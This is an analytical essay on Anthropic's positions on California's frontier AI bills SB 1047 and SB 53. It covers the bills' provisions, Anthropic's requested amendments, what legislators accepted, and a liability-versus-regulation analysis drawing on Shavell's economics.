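# Anthropic's positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 frontier AI bills

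## The two bills and the terms of the dispute

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Both bills identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mostly on disclosure, became law in September 2025.

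Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, told legislators in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only if it was heavily amended. In August it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. People disagree about whether these positions are consistent and whose interests they served.

### Anthropic's stake

Both bills covered Anthropic's own work. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said it expected SB 1047 to affect itself and the other large frontier laboratories, but mostly not smaller companies. Testing, reporting and audit requirements cost these large laboratories money and can delay their releases, and liability could cost them much more.

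Anthropic also maintains that the danger is real. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in its analysis of SB 1047 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the July letter, Anthropic (2024) predicted that AI systems would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, either through misuse in cyberattacks or bioweapons production or by acting destructively on their own. It also said that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage those risks. A company that believes this has a reason to want regulation even when the rules burden it.

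Both interests bear on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the RSP, the company tests each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and adopts stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. In July 2024, Anthropic described the RSP as the first such policy in the industry, less than a year old, and a reasonable burden for anyone who could afford to train a frontier model. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar plans, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one. A law that made such plans compulsory would therefore require little new from Anthropic and more from a competitor without a plan. Outsiders could not tell whether support for that law came from concern about safety or from commercial calculation.

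The committee's analysis began with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that those companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

### Chronology

The dates of SB 1047's passage through the legislature come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

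| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 3 July 2024 | The Assembly amends it and sends it to the Appropriations Committee |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic sends that committee its "support if amended" letter |
| 15 August 2024 | The committee approves the bill with substantial amendments, 11–3 |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic writes to Newsom about the amended bill |
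| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16, and the Senate accepts the changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. After the veto, he convened academics and other experts to propose a policy framework for frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The law requires "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). In endorsing the bill, Anthropic said that it would still rather have federal rules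 than a patchwork of state ones. That preference raises the question of preemption, because Congress could override California's law.

### SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024

The text that Anthropic criticised in July was the bill's ninth version, and some earlier changes had made it stricter. In June the privacy committee made outside audits mandatory, where the previous text had offered only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. It also removed an exemption for models that developers themselves certified as lacking dangerous capabilities. The committee's June analysis gives the fullest account of the resulting text. *California Dreamin* (2024), the law firm Foley's summary of the 3 July text, shows the same main parts still in place.

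SB 1047 applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. No existing model had reached the main computing threshold, according to two estimates. The committee put the threshold at about ten times the computation used for any existing model. Foley estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra had already reached half of it, and expected other models to pass it within a year.

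SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million caused by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious or violent felony. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

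Before training a covered model, a developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's term for a plan like an RSP. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the bill said this did not mean full or practical certainty. The SSP also had to name specific tests, describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state when the developer would shut a model down. The developer had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the plan every year, and send each new version to the state within ten business days. If an unreasonable risk remained after training, the developer could not use the model commercially or release it.

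Developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model itself and any derivatives they controlled. The limit to derivatives they controlled mattered to people who work with open models, which anyone can download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers could not control copies held by others, and the committee's amendments excluded those copies from the shutdown requirement. From 2028, developers would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

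The committee acknowledged that responsibility for modified models was harder to settle. The original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned, as long as the extra training stayed below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee cited figures suggesting that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) can begin to change a model's behaviour, which is about one 65-millionth of the some 13 trillion tokens used in GPT-4's original training. It doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of later changes.

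SB 1047 proposed a regulator, the Frontier Model Division (FMD), to run the system. It would accredit auditors, review developers' annual certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. From 2027 it could also change the computing thresholds, but not the $100 million cost threshold. The June amendments placed the FMD inside an existing body, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community.

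The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court for damages, a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. The committee's summary listed actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety as a condition for those remedies, but not for civil penalties. Those penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

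Some duties fell outside the developer's own safety work. Companies that run large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and assess whether the customer planned to train one. They had to keep the records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Developers and cluster operators both had to publish uniform price schedules.

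SB 1047's whistleblower rules barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. California law already protected workers who reported breaches of state law. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the bill went further by letting employees report any model capable of causing critical harm, even if no one had broken a law.

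The privacy committee considered the bill's requirements modest. It called the risk assessments "the bare minimum" and noted that they resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. The trade associations that opposed the bill disagreed, and Anthropic also disagreed, but on narrower grounds.

Much of Anthropic's disagreement was about when the state could act. SB 1047 allowed pre-harm enforcement, which is state action against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. For example, the Attorney General could seek penalties over a deficient SSP. Courts can also act before harm occurs by granting injunctive relief, an order to do or stop doing something. Anthropic proposed replacing most of these pre-harm powers with what it called a deterrence model, under which companies choose their own precautions and face liability if poor ones contribute to a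 catastrophe.

The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which the bill's supporters published, describes reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and calls it the most common standard in existing liability law. The change roughly shifted the test from how safe the model will turn out to be to how the developer behaved.

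### The Appropriations Committee and the letter

Anthropic addressed its July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Formally, the committee reviews bills that would cost the state money, after a policy committee has approved them and before the full house votes. Roughly 80 percent of bills take this route, according to Capitol Weekly, and a bill that set up a new state regulator was bound to do so.

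Bills that meet a cost threshold, $150,000 in the Assembly and $50,000 in the Senate, go onto the "suspense file", a list that the committee decides all at once. CalMatters (2026) describes the file's original purpose as weighing spending proposals against one another. In practice it also lets a few legislators stop a bill without explaining why. In May 2026 the two houses' committees killed 259 of the 969 bills before them. Reporting on an earlier round, CalMatters (2025) found that only lobbyists, lawmakers, a handful of staff and the governor's policy team would know exactly why most of the bills had died.

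Bills that survive the suspense file may be amended. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) for 15 August, the day of the decision on SB 1047, begins with seven bills by a single senator. The committee held three of them, passed three "as amended" and passed one unchanged. California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees' Actions* explains that the changes can come from the committee or from the bill's own author. The distinction may matter less than it seems to, because an author who fears losing a bill has good reason to volunteer amendments. The weeks before 15 August were therefore the time for a company that wanted SB 1047 rewritten to ask for changes.

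In a "support if amended" letter, the sender declines to support a bill as written but offers to back it if legislators make the changes it lists. Anthropic promised its support if legislators made every change on its list, and said that it "may or may not" support a bill containing only some of them. Wiener would therefore have to make concessions without knowing whether a partial set would secure the company's support.

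### Two senses of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to regulate. Firms can bring it about in two ways. Suppose a state is considering a rule that every AI developer must pay for an expensive yearly audit. A wealthy developer might lobby for the rule because poorer competitors will struggle to pay, which is capture by burdening rivals. Or it might lobby to remove the audit because it does not want auditors in its own offices, which is capture by weakening the rules that bind it.

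People use the same phrase for both, yet evidence for one is often evidence against the other. Anthropic's request to abolish the Frontier Model Division (FMD) would have spared every frontier developer a regulator. This is what one would expect of a company protecting itself, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden competitors. Its support for compulsory safety plans fits a plan to burden competitors better, since the requirement would bind Anthropic too but would weigh most on companies that had no plan.

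The $100 million threshold makes it difficult to argue that SB 1047 was aimed at small start-ups, but the bill could still have given Anthropic an advantage over other large laboratories, or over a company that hoped to become one.

Anthropic's record can be read in three ways. On the first reading, the company sought rules that would cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and its warnings about catastrophe helped win support for them. If so, its proposals should closely match its existing practices and burden other companies most. On the second, Anthropic used its reputation for caution to remove the parts of a bill that could really constrain it, then supported what was left. If so, some obligations should have been dropped at its request, with nothing of similar force replacing them.

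The remaining reading is that Anthropic consistently believed regulators of an immature technology should make companies disclose their safety plans, give them strong incentives to make the plans work, and leave detailed rules until people know which precautions are effective. If so, its principles should stay the same across bills, even when they burden Anthropic, and its demands should grow as the science matures. Anthropic gave a rough timeline for this in August 2024, when it told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years".

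## What Anthropic asked for in July 2024

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the seven-page letter of 23 July 2024. Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) made it public two days later. In the letter, Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 "in its current form", called the bill's aims worthy, and set out a rewritten version it would support if legislators accepted all of it. They eventually made many of the changes but left out many others, as Anthropic told Newsom in August.

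### What Anthropic would have kept

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the ideas that frontier AI companies should have a plan like a safety and security protocol (SSP), that the public should get honest information about how the plans work, and that companies should have an incentive to make the plans effective. The incentive is the difficult part, because a company can write a plan that looks thorough but does little to prevent harm.

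SB 1047 supplied the incentive mainly by letting the state judge the plan. Anthropic wanted to supply it through liability, and proposed this framework:

1. A company whose model costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP. The state does not prescribe or enforce what is in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state acts only to make sure that companies publish their SSPs and tell the truth about following them.
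3. If a catastrophe occurs, and a company's SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it, the company shares liability. This holds even if someone else, such as a terrorist using the model, was partly to blame.

Anthropic called the liability rule the core of its proposal. The rule would hold AI developers to a higher standard than courts apply to most manufacturers. Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's maker, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. It described the resulting bill as mostly a clarification of tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible.

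The detailed list of amendments gave the state somewhat more power than this framework suggests. The state could also act against a company that failed to "implement" its SSP, and against imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety. A company therefore could not ignore its published plan, but it could write an undemanding one and follow it fully. Enforcement gives companies a reason to do this, because they can only be held to what they promise. The liability rule discourages it, because a weak plan would count against the company after a catastrophe. The proposal depends on companies fearing that liability more than they want a plan that is easy to follow.

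### The list of changes

The table sets Anthropic's main requests beside the 3 July text of the bill.

| Subject | SB 1047 on 3 July 2024 | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| State action before harm | Penalties for breaking any of the developer's duties | Action only over a missing, unpublished or unimplemented SSP, materially false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk |
| Liability after a catastrophe | The FMD drafts model jury instructions that compare the SSP with those of similar developers | The SSP's quality becomes a factor in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care |
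| Regulator | The new FMD | No FMD |
| Computing thresholds | The FMD updates them every year | GovOps may only raise the coverage threshold |
| Access to the SSP | The developer sends it to the FMD | The developer publishes a redacted version and keeps a copy for five years |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Staff and contractors may report a breach of the developer's safety duties or a dangerous model | Employees may report false statements about the SSP or failure to follow it |
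| Fine-tuned models | Count as new models from 3 × 10^25 operations | Count as new models from $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater |
| Model weights | A court may order deletion after harm or an imminent risk | "Full securing" instead of deletion |
| Certification | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury or criminal penalties |
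| Critical harm | Includes other harms of similar gravity | No catch-all, and an exclusion for US military and intelligence operations |
| Cloud customers and prices | Identity checks and uniform public price schedules | Neither |

One of Anthropic's requests would have strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish redacted versions of their safety and security protocols. The July text required developers to send the protocols to the Frontier Model Division but not to publish anything. With publication, outside researchers and journalists could have read and compared the plans.

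Anthropic argued that the FMD should be abolished because, under the rest of its proposal, the state would not judge SSPs and so would not need an agency to do it. It also objected that the FMD would have a broad but vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and that, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", the agency might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large laboratories.

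How much power the FMD would have had is debatable. The July text required developers only to "consider" the FMD's guidance, but it also let the FMD issue standards with more specific requirements under the developers' duties, and required it to explain in its jury instructions how its regulations should count. A company might have been free to depart from the guidance but still have lost a lawsuit for doing so.

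Anthropic wanted GovOps to be able to raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models as people learned which ones were safe. This makes sense if 10^26 operations is a cautious starting point. But if researchers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation, only the legislature could have widened the law to cover them. The July text shared part of this weakness, since even the FMD could not change the $100 million cost threshold.

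Anthropic's whistleblower request matters most for a company with a weak SSP. Suppose an engineer believes her employer's new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company is following an SSP that never mentions pathogens. The July text would bar her employer from punishing her for taking her concern to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Anthropic's version would protect her only if the company had lied about its SSP or failed to follow it.

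Anthropic feared that the broader rule would produce "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. Some employee in a large company will eventually misjudge a safe model, and the July text let officials publish a complaint if they thought doing so served the public interest. But that is more a reason to restrict publication than to leave the employee unprotected. Anthropic had a better case on contractors, pointing out that the bill's wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors, which could mean thousands of businesses.

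Anthropic said that in its experience a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people trying to deal with the problem. Fifteen days may be reasonable for working out why a safeguard failed. But developers also had to report theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Fifteen days is a long time in that case, because the thief can copy the weights at once.

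Anthropic's proposed limits on enforcement would also have affected duties that it did not ask legislators to delete. Its three grounds for state action before harm did not include late incident reports, missed annual outside audits (required from 2028), or the inability to shut a model down. Read literally, the proposal would have given the state no way to enforce these duties until a risk became imminent.

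Anthropic based its requests about testing on practical experience. It called plans like SSPs "wet clay" and said that a training run may last several months, so a developer cannot list every test in reproducible detail before it starts. Critics replied that a company unable to describe a test precisely may also be unable to run it reliably. Both points can be right, since a developer can describe its existing tests but not those it will invent during training. Anthropic also noted that the July text might create a catch-22. The text required developers to assess a model before using it or giving the public access, and a strict reader might conclude that outside testers could not access a model until someone had tested it.

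"Full securing" meant deleting all copies of the weights except a minimal number kept under high security. Anthropic argued that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create. A court could reverse a mistaken order for full securing, but not a mistaken deletion. However, full securing leaves a dangerous model in existence, and someone may steal it.

The other deletions Anthropic requested had less to do with safety. It wanted to remove the requirement for uniform price schedules, which, as it pointed out, do little to prevent catastrophes. It also wanted to drop the identity checks on cloud customers because they duplicated federal requirements, though that argument holds only while the federal requirements remain in place.

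### A weak plan under the bill and under the proposal

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. The developer's SSP lists a few general tests, doesn't address the possibility that users will modify the model, and doesn't state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer publishes this plan, follows it and describes it honestly, and nothing has gone wrong.

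Under the July text, the company has broken the law, because an SSP had to cover modifications and shutdown conditions. The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of computing costs ($15 million) for a first violation from 2026 onwards, and up to 30 percent ($45 million) for a later one. The court could not order the company to shut down or delete the model, because the model has caused no harm and poses no imminent risk. The company would break the law again if it released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

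Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would be in compliance. The Attorney General might think its safety and security protocol was hopeless but could not act on that opinion until a catastrophe was imminent.

Now suppose attackers follow the model's precise instructions for disabling part of the electricity grid and cause $600 million of damage, which is above the $500 million threshold for a critical harm. Under the July text, the Attorney General could add a claim for damages, including punitive damages, and could ask the court to order the model shut down or deleted. Victims could also sue under ordinary tort law, which the bill left in place.

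Under the proposal, the $600 million loss would trigger the liability rule. A court would consider the quality of the company's SSP in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. If competitors' plans included a test that would have revealed the problem, and this company's plan did not, the company would probably share liability with the attackers. If the plan was weak only on biological weapons, that weakness would not count, because it did not contribute to this disaster. If the damage had been $400 million, the new rule would not have applied, and victims would have had to rely on existing law.

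The July text of the bill and Anthropic's proposed version differ much more in what the state could do before a disaster than in how liability would work after one. The July text already let juries weigh the quality of a company's safety and security protocol, although California's Judicial Council could decline to adopt the jury instructions proposed by the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic wanted to write that principle into the law and remove most of the state's power to act earlier. That power was limited, though, because a $15 million penalty is unlikely to deter a company that can spend $150 million on one training run.

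### The case for waiting

Anthropic's best evidence that the science was immature was its own experience with the RSP. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining the policy, but Anthropic reported that the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". They knew their own models better than any outsider and were writing rules for a single company, yet they could not tell how the rules would work until they used them. A state agency writing standards for several companies would know less and would probably correct its mistakes more slowly.

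A mistaken standard can also do more damage than no standard. If regulators required companies to measure the danger of biological misuse by asking models exam questions about pathogens, researchers might later discover that a model with a modest score can guide a beginner through laboratory work. A company free to choose its own methods could switch to a better test the next day, while a company bound by the rule would have to keep running the old one and could cite its passing score as proof of safety. This is what Anthropic meant when it warned about "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

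Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, made the general form of this argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). If a regulator cannot see how much risk each company creates and must set one standard for all, that standard will be too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. Liability avoids this by letting each company, which knows its own risks, decide what precautions to take.

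The argument does not quite fit the July text. SB 1047 specified which topics an SSP had to address but let developers choose their own tests and safeguards. However, developers could not be sure that their choices would satisfy the "reasonable assurance" standard. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, that standard probably demanded more than reasonable care does and had far less precedent behind it. Anthropic's complaint that the bill was unpredictable is therefore stronger than its complaint that the bill was prescriptive. Anthropic was still making the second complaint in September 2025, when it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

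Under liability, a court still has to decide which precautions were good enough, but only after a disaster. Critics of the letter observed that courts have no resident AI experts either, and that Anthropic had not explained how a judge should assess an SSP. Unlike a regulator, a court would know which danger had materialised, could hear expert witnesses, and could see what other developers were doing at the time. This would help it assign blame, but too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

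Anthropic also suggested that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is a weak point in the proposal, because a disaster would also endanger everyone else within its reach. The incentive would have worked best on companies that already shared Anthropic's worries, since a company that thinks a catastrophe impossible will not spend money to avoid being sued for one. When Shavell extended his model to companies that underestimate their own risks, he found that liability deterred them even less, while a better-informed regulator could correct the error.

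### Harms larger than the company

A company also cannot pay more than it has, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. Economists call a company that cannot pay its full liability "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

If a company worth $20 billion has a model that causes $200 billion of harm, the company loses everything and still pays for only a tenth of the damage. A safety measure that reduces the chance of this disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to society. But the company compares the measure's cost with its own expected losses, which without the measure are 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million.

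The measure's savings on that $400 million depend on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The measure then halves the expected loss, so the company will spend up to $200 million on it. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. If the measure is what reasonable care requires, adopting it removes the whole expected loss, and the company will spend up to $400 million.

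This problem is less severe under the negligence rule Anthropic proposed than under strict liability. Shavell proved generally that under negligence, companies begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause. A company would have a financial reason to take a measure costing $300 million under Anthropic's rule but not under strict liability. Neither rule would give the company a financial reason to take a measure costing $1 billion, even though society would gain $2 billion from the measure.

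The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on companies knowing what counts as reasonable care. Shavell assumed that they know exactly, but Anthropic argued for waiting on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions were adequate. If a company cannot tell whether the safety measure will protect it in court, the measure may save it much less than $400 million. The immature science therefore weakens the case for both the regulator's standards and the legal rule that Anthropic wanted instead.

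The figures above are kind to liability in other ways. A company worth $20 billion on the stock market may owe most of that value to expected future sales, which could vanish after a catastrophe. Victims may also fail to trace the disaster to a particular model. Shavell included this possibility in his 1983 model, in which society wants to minimise

x + p(x) × h

while the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

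Here x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm, y is the company's assets, and q is the chance that someone sues the company after the harm. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If q is one half, the company in the example will spend only half as much on the safety measure as it would if a lawsuit were certain.

Shavell used this model to compare liability, regulation and a combination of the two. Liability alone is best only if companies can pay for the worst harm they might cause and will certainly face a lawsuit. If their assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, regulation alone does as well as the combination. The combination is best between those extremes. The regulator should then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to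 take more care than the standard requires.

This gives Anthropic part of what it wanted. Strong liability is a good reason for regulators to demand less, but it justifies demanding nothing of an SSP's contents only if companies can pay for the catastrophes they cause. A $20 billion company could pay in the $600 million example, but it probably could not pay for mass casualties from a biological weapon. If the disaster were large enough, there might also be no working courts in which to sue.

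In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, but does know how much a given amount of care reduces the risk. Anthropic denied that anyone in government knew even that much about AI. If Anthropic was right, a mandatory standard might have cost money without making anyone safer, and the model can't be used to show that the combination would have been better. Shavell wrote that the value of safety regulation is limited by the regulator's ability to devise good rules.

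Shavell's later article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), reduced the choice to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it will face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI in 2024, the first favoured Anthropic's position and the next two favoured regulating the largest risks. Liability is probably cheaper to run while nothing goes wrong, since the state would not need an FMD. Shavell thought activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment should generally face direct regulation.

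Whether deterrence works therefore depends largely on whether smaller accidents come first. If several accidents costing around $1 billion come before a much larger one, companies can pay for them, courts can develop a standard of reasonable care, and other developers will have a strong reason to improve. If the first serious accident costs $200 billion, nobody will have learned from a smaller one. Anthropic gave no argument that the smaller accidents would come first, and it thought models were likely to become capable of large-scale harm in the near future.

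Some measures could make liability work better without giving a regulator power over SSPs. The state could require developers to carry insurance, so that each company pays in advance for the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful otherwise. Published SSPs would help insurers, but insurers would face the same uncertainty about which precautions work. The state could also hold related companies liable, as the July text already did where a group had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying. Anthropic proposed neither changing that provision nor requiring insurance.

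Criminal law is another way around the limit, because the prospect of prison can influence executives whose company has already put all its assets at risk. The July text used it only narrowly, requiring a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Anthropic asked legislators to remove even that. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company could still have been sued for false statements about an SSP, but the officer could not have been prosecuted for perjury.

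Several critics thought the letter conceded too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed many of the later amendments in his *Guide to SB 1047*, published on the forum LessWrong, but thought compromises in line with Anthropic's letter weakened the bill's protections. The Institute for Law & AI considered SB 1047's requirements and penalties reasonable and wanted to add strict liability, so that developers would pay for harm even when they had followed the rules. Strict liability would also correct a gap in Anthropic's proposal, which gave a company that took reasonable care no financial reason to ask whether a model was worth building. In the example above, such a company would still leave society with a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected cost of $2 billion.

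Other critics argued that the state needed the FMD because dangerous models might arrive soon. A new agency takes years to hire people and learn its subject, so a government that waits for the science to mature will have no experts when it does. One reply is that biological weapons and major cyberattacks are matters for federal agencies, whose powers a small California office could not match. That weakens the case for relying on the FMD in an emergency, but the state would still need officials who can recognise a bad SSP. Anthropic's plan to let best practices "emerge" from published SSPs left the work of judging those SSPs to outsiders and the companies.

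Anthropic's defenders also argued that the original bill could not have become law, and that a weaker bill with a chance of passing was better. Anthropic made a similar argument. It blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside the bill's core safety measures and said that removing them could broaden support. Critics answered that the stronger version might have had a better chance if Anthropic, one of the few companies the bill covered, had supported it.

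## What the August 2024 amendments changed in SB 1047

The Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on 7 August 2024 and passed it with amendments on 15 August. The amended text appeared in print on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on the floor on 22 August, according to the history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains both rounds of amendments, so a few of its details may come from the floor amendments.

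The amended bill gave Anthropic most of what it wanted on penalties, perjury and publication, but legislators refused its requests on incident deadlines, cloud customers and what whistleblowers could report.

| Anthropic asked for | Amended text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm only over a missing or ignored SSP, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties based on training cost only if a violation causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety | Met, and went further |
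| The same limits on court orders | Injunctions available for any violation | Refused |
| SSP quality as a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | One of four factors whenever a court judges reasonable care | Met |
| No FMD | FMD removed | Met, but its main powers moved to GovOps |
| GovOps may only raise the coverage threshold | GovOps updates the computing thresholds every year, in either direction | Partly met |
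| Developers publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years | Developers publish a redacted SSP and keep the full one until five years after the model's withdrawal | Met |
| No mention of perjury or criminal penalties | A senior officer signs a statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury | Met |
| No uniform price schedules | Removed | Met |
| Fine-tuned models count as new from $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | They count as new from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million | Met, without the 10 percent test |
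| Outside testers can use a model before the developer has assessed it | No prior assessment needed for training or reasonable evaluation | Met |
| Less exact test plans before training | The SSP sets out a testing procedure, and reproducible records are due only before release | Partly met |
| "Full securing" of model weights instead of deletion | No mention of deletion, but courts may order any appropriate relief | Partly met |
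| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors may not silence or punish staff, but can use the developer's reporting system | Partly met |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the SSP | Protection for reports of any breach of the developer's safety duties, or of any dangerous model | Refused |
| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
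| No identity checks on cloud customers | Checks remain | Refused |
| No catch-all in "critical harm", and an exclusion for US military and intelligence operations | Catch-all remains, with no such exclusion | Refused |

The last refusal was only partial. The final text suspended a developer's safety duties wherever they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, an exception that would have covered some military work.

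The $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models would have made little difference at first. SB 1047's main test paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which implies a price of about $1 million for every 10^24 operations. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so anyone who met the computing threshold would also meet the $10 million one. The dollar threshold would start to matter if computing fell to less than a third of that price, or if GovOps lowered the computing threshold. It gave small developers lasting protection in both cases, because only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from an inflation adjustment.

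The same condition created what looks like a drafting mistake. The original developer remained responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned below the computing threshold, but the final text counted such a copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new model nor a derivative of the old one, even though the privacy committee had worried about cheap fine-tuning in June. The developer's SSP still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which partly filled the gap.

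### Changes that made the bill stricter

Several amendments added to the burden on large developers or their auditors. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the FMD would only have issued guidance for auditors, but the amendments required GovOps to write binding rules for them. The Attorney General could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found. The final text required annual audits from 2026, two years earlier than before, and made developers publish redacted audit reports.

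The final text also dropped the certificate of compliance that developers would have needed before release, and it did not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. A developer that did poorly in an audit could therefore still release its model, although the public could read about the problems.

The amendments also narrowed an exception for public information. The June text excluded harm caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", so a developer might have escaped responsibility if its model pieced together a method for making a virus from dozens of obscure but public scientific papers. The final text excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and the overview gives the synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what the bill would now cover. Another amendment helped developers by confirming that they were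 not responsible for harm to which their model made no material contribution.

The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the FMD, and expanded it from five members to nine. The new members would have included experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GovOps would have needed the board's approval for its regulations and guidance. One seat was reserved for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have excluded Anthropic or OpenAI employees who held shares in their company.

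### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Before the amendments, SB 1047 required a developer's safety and security protocol to give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required a protocol that, if the developer carried it out successfully, would satisfy a duty to take reasonable care to avoid that risk.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, using every method that specialists recommend, and releases the model after it passes. An outsider later finds a new way to phrase requests that gets past the safeguards. Under the old standard, the state could argue that the tests had never provided reasonable assurance, since they missed the problem. Under the new standard, the state would have to show that a reasonable developer would have looked for it.

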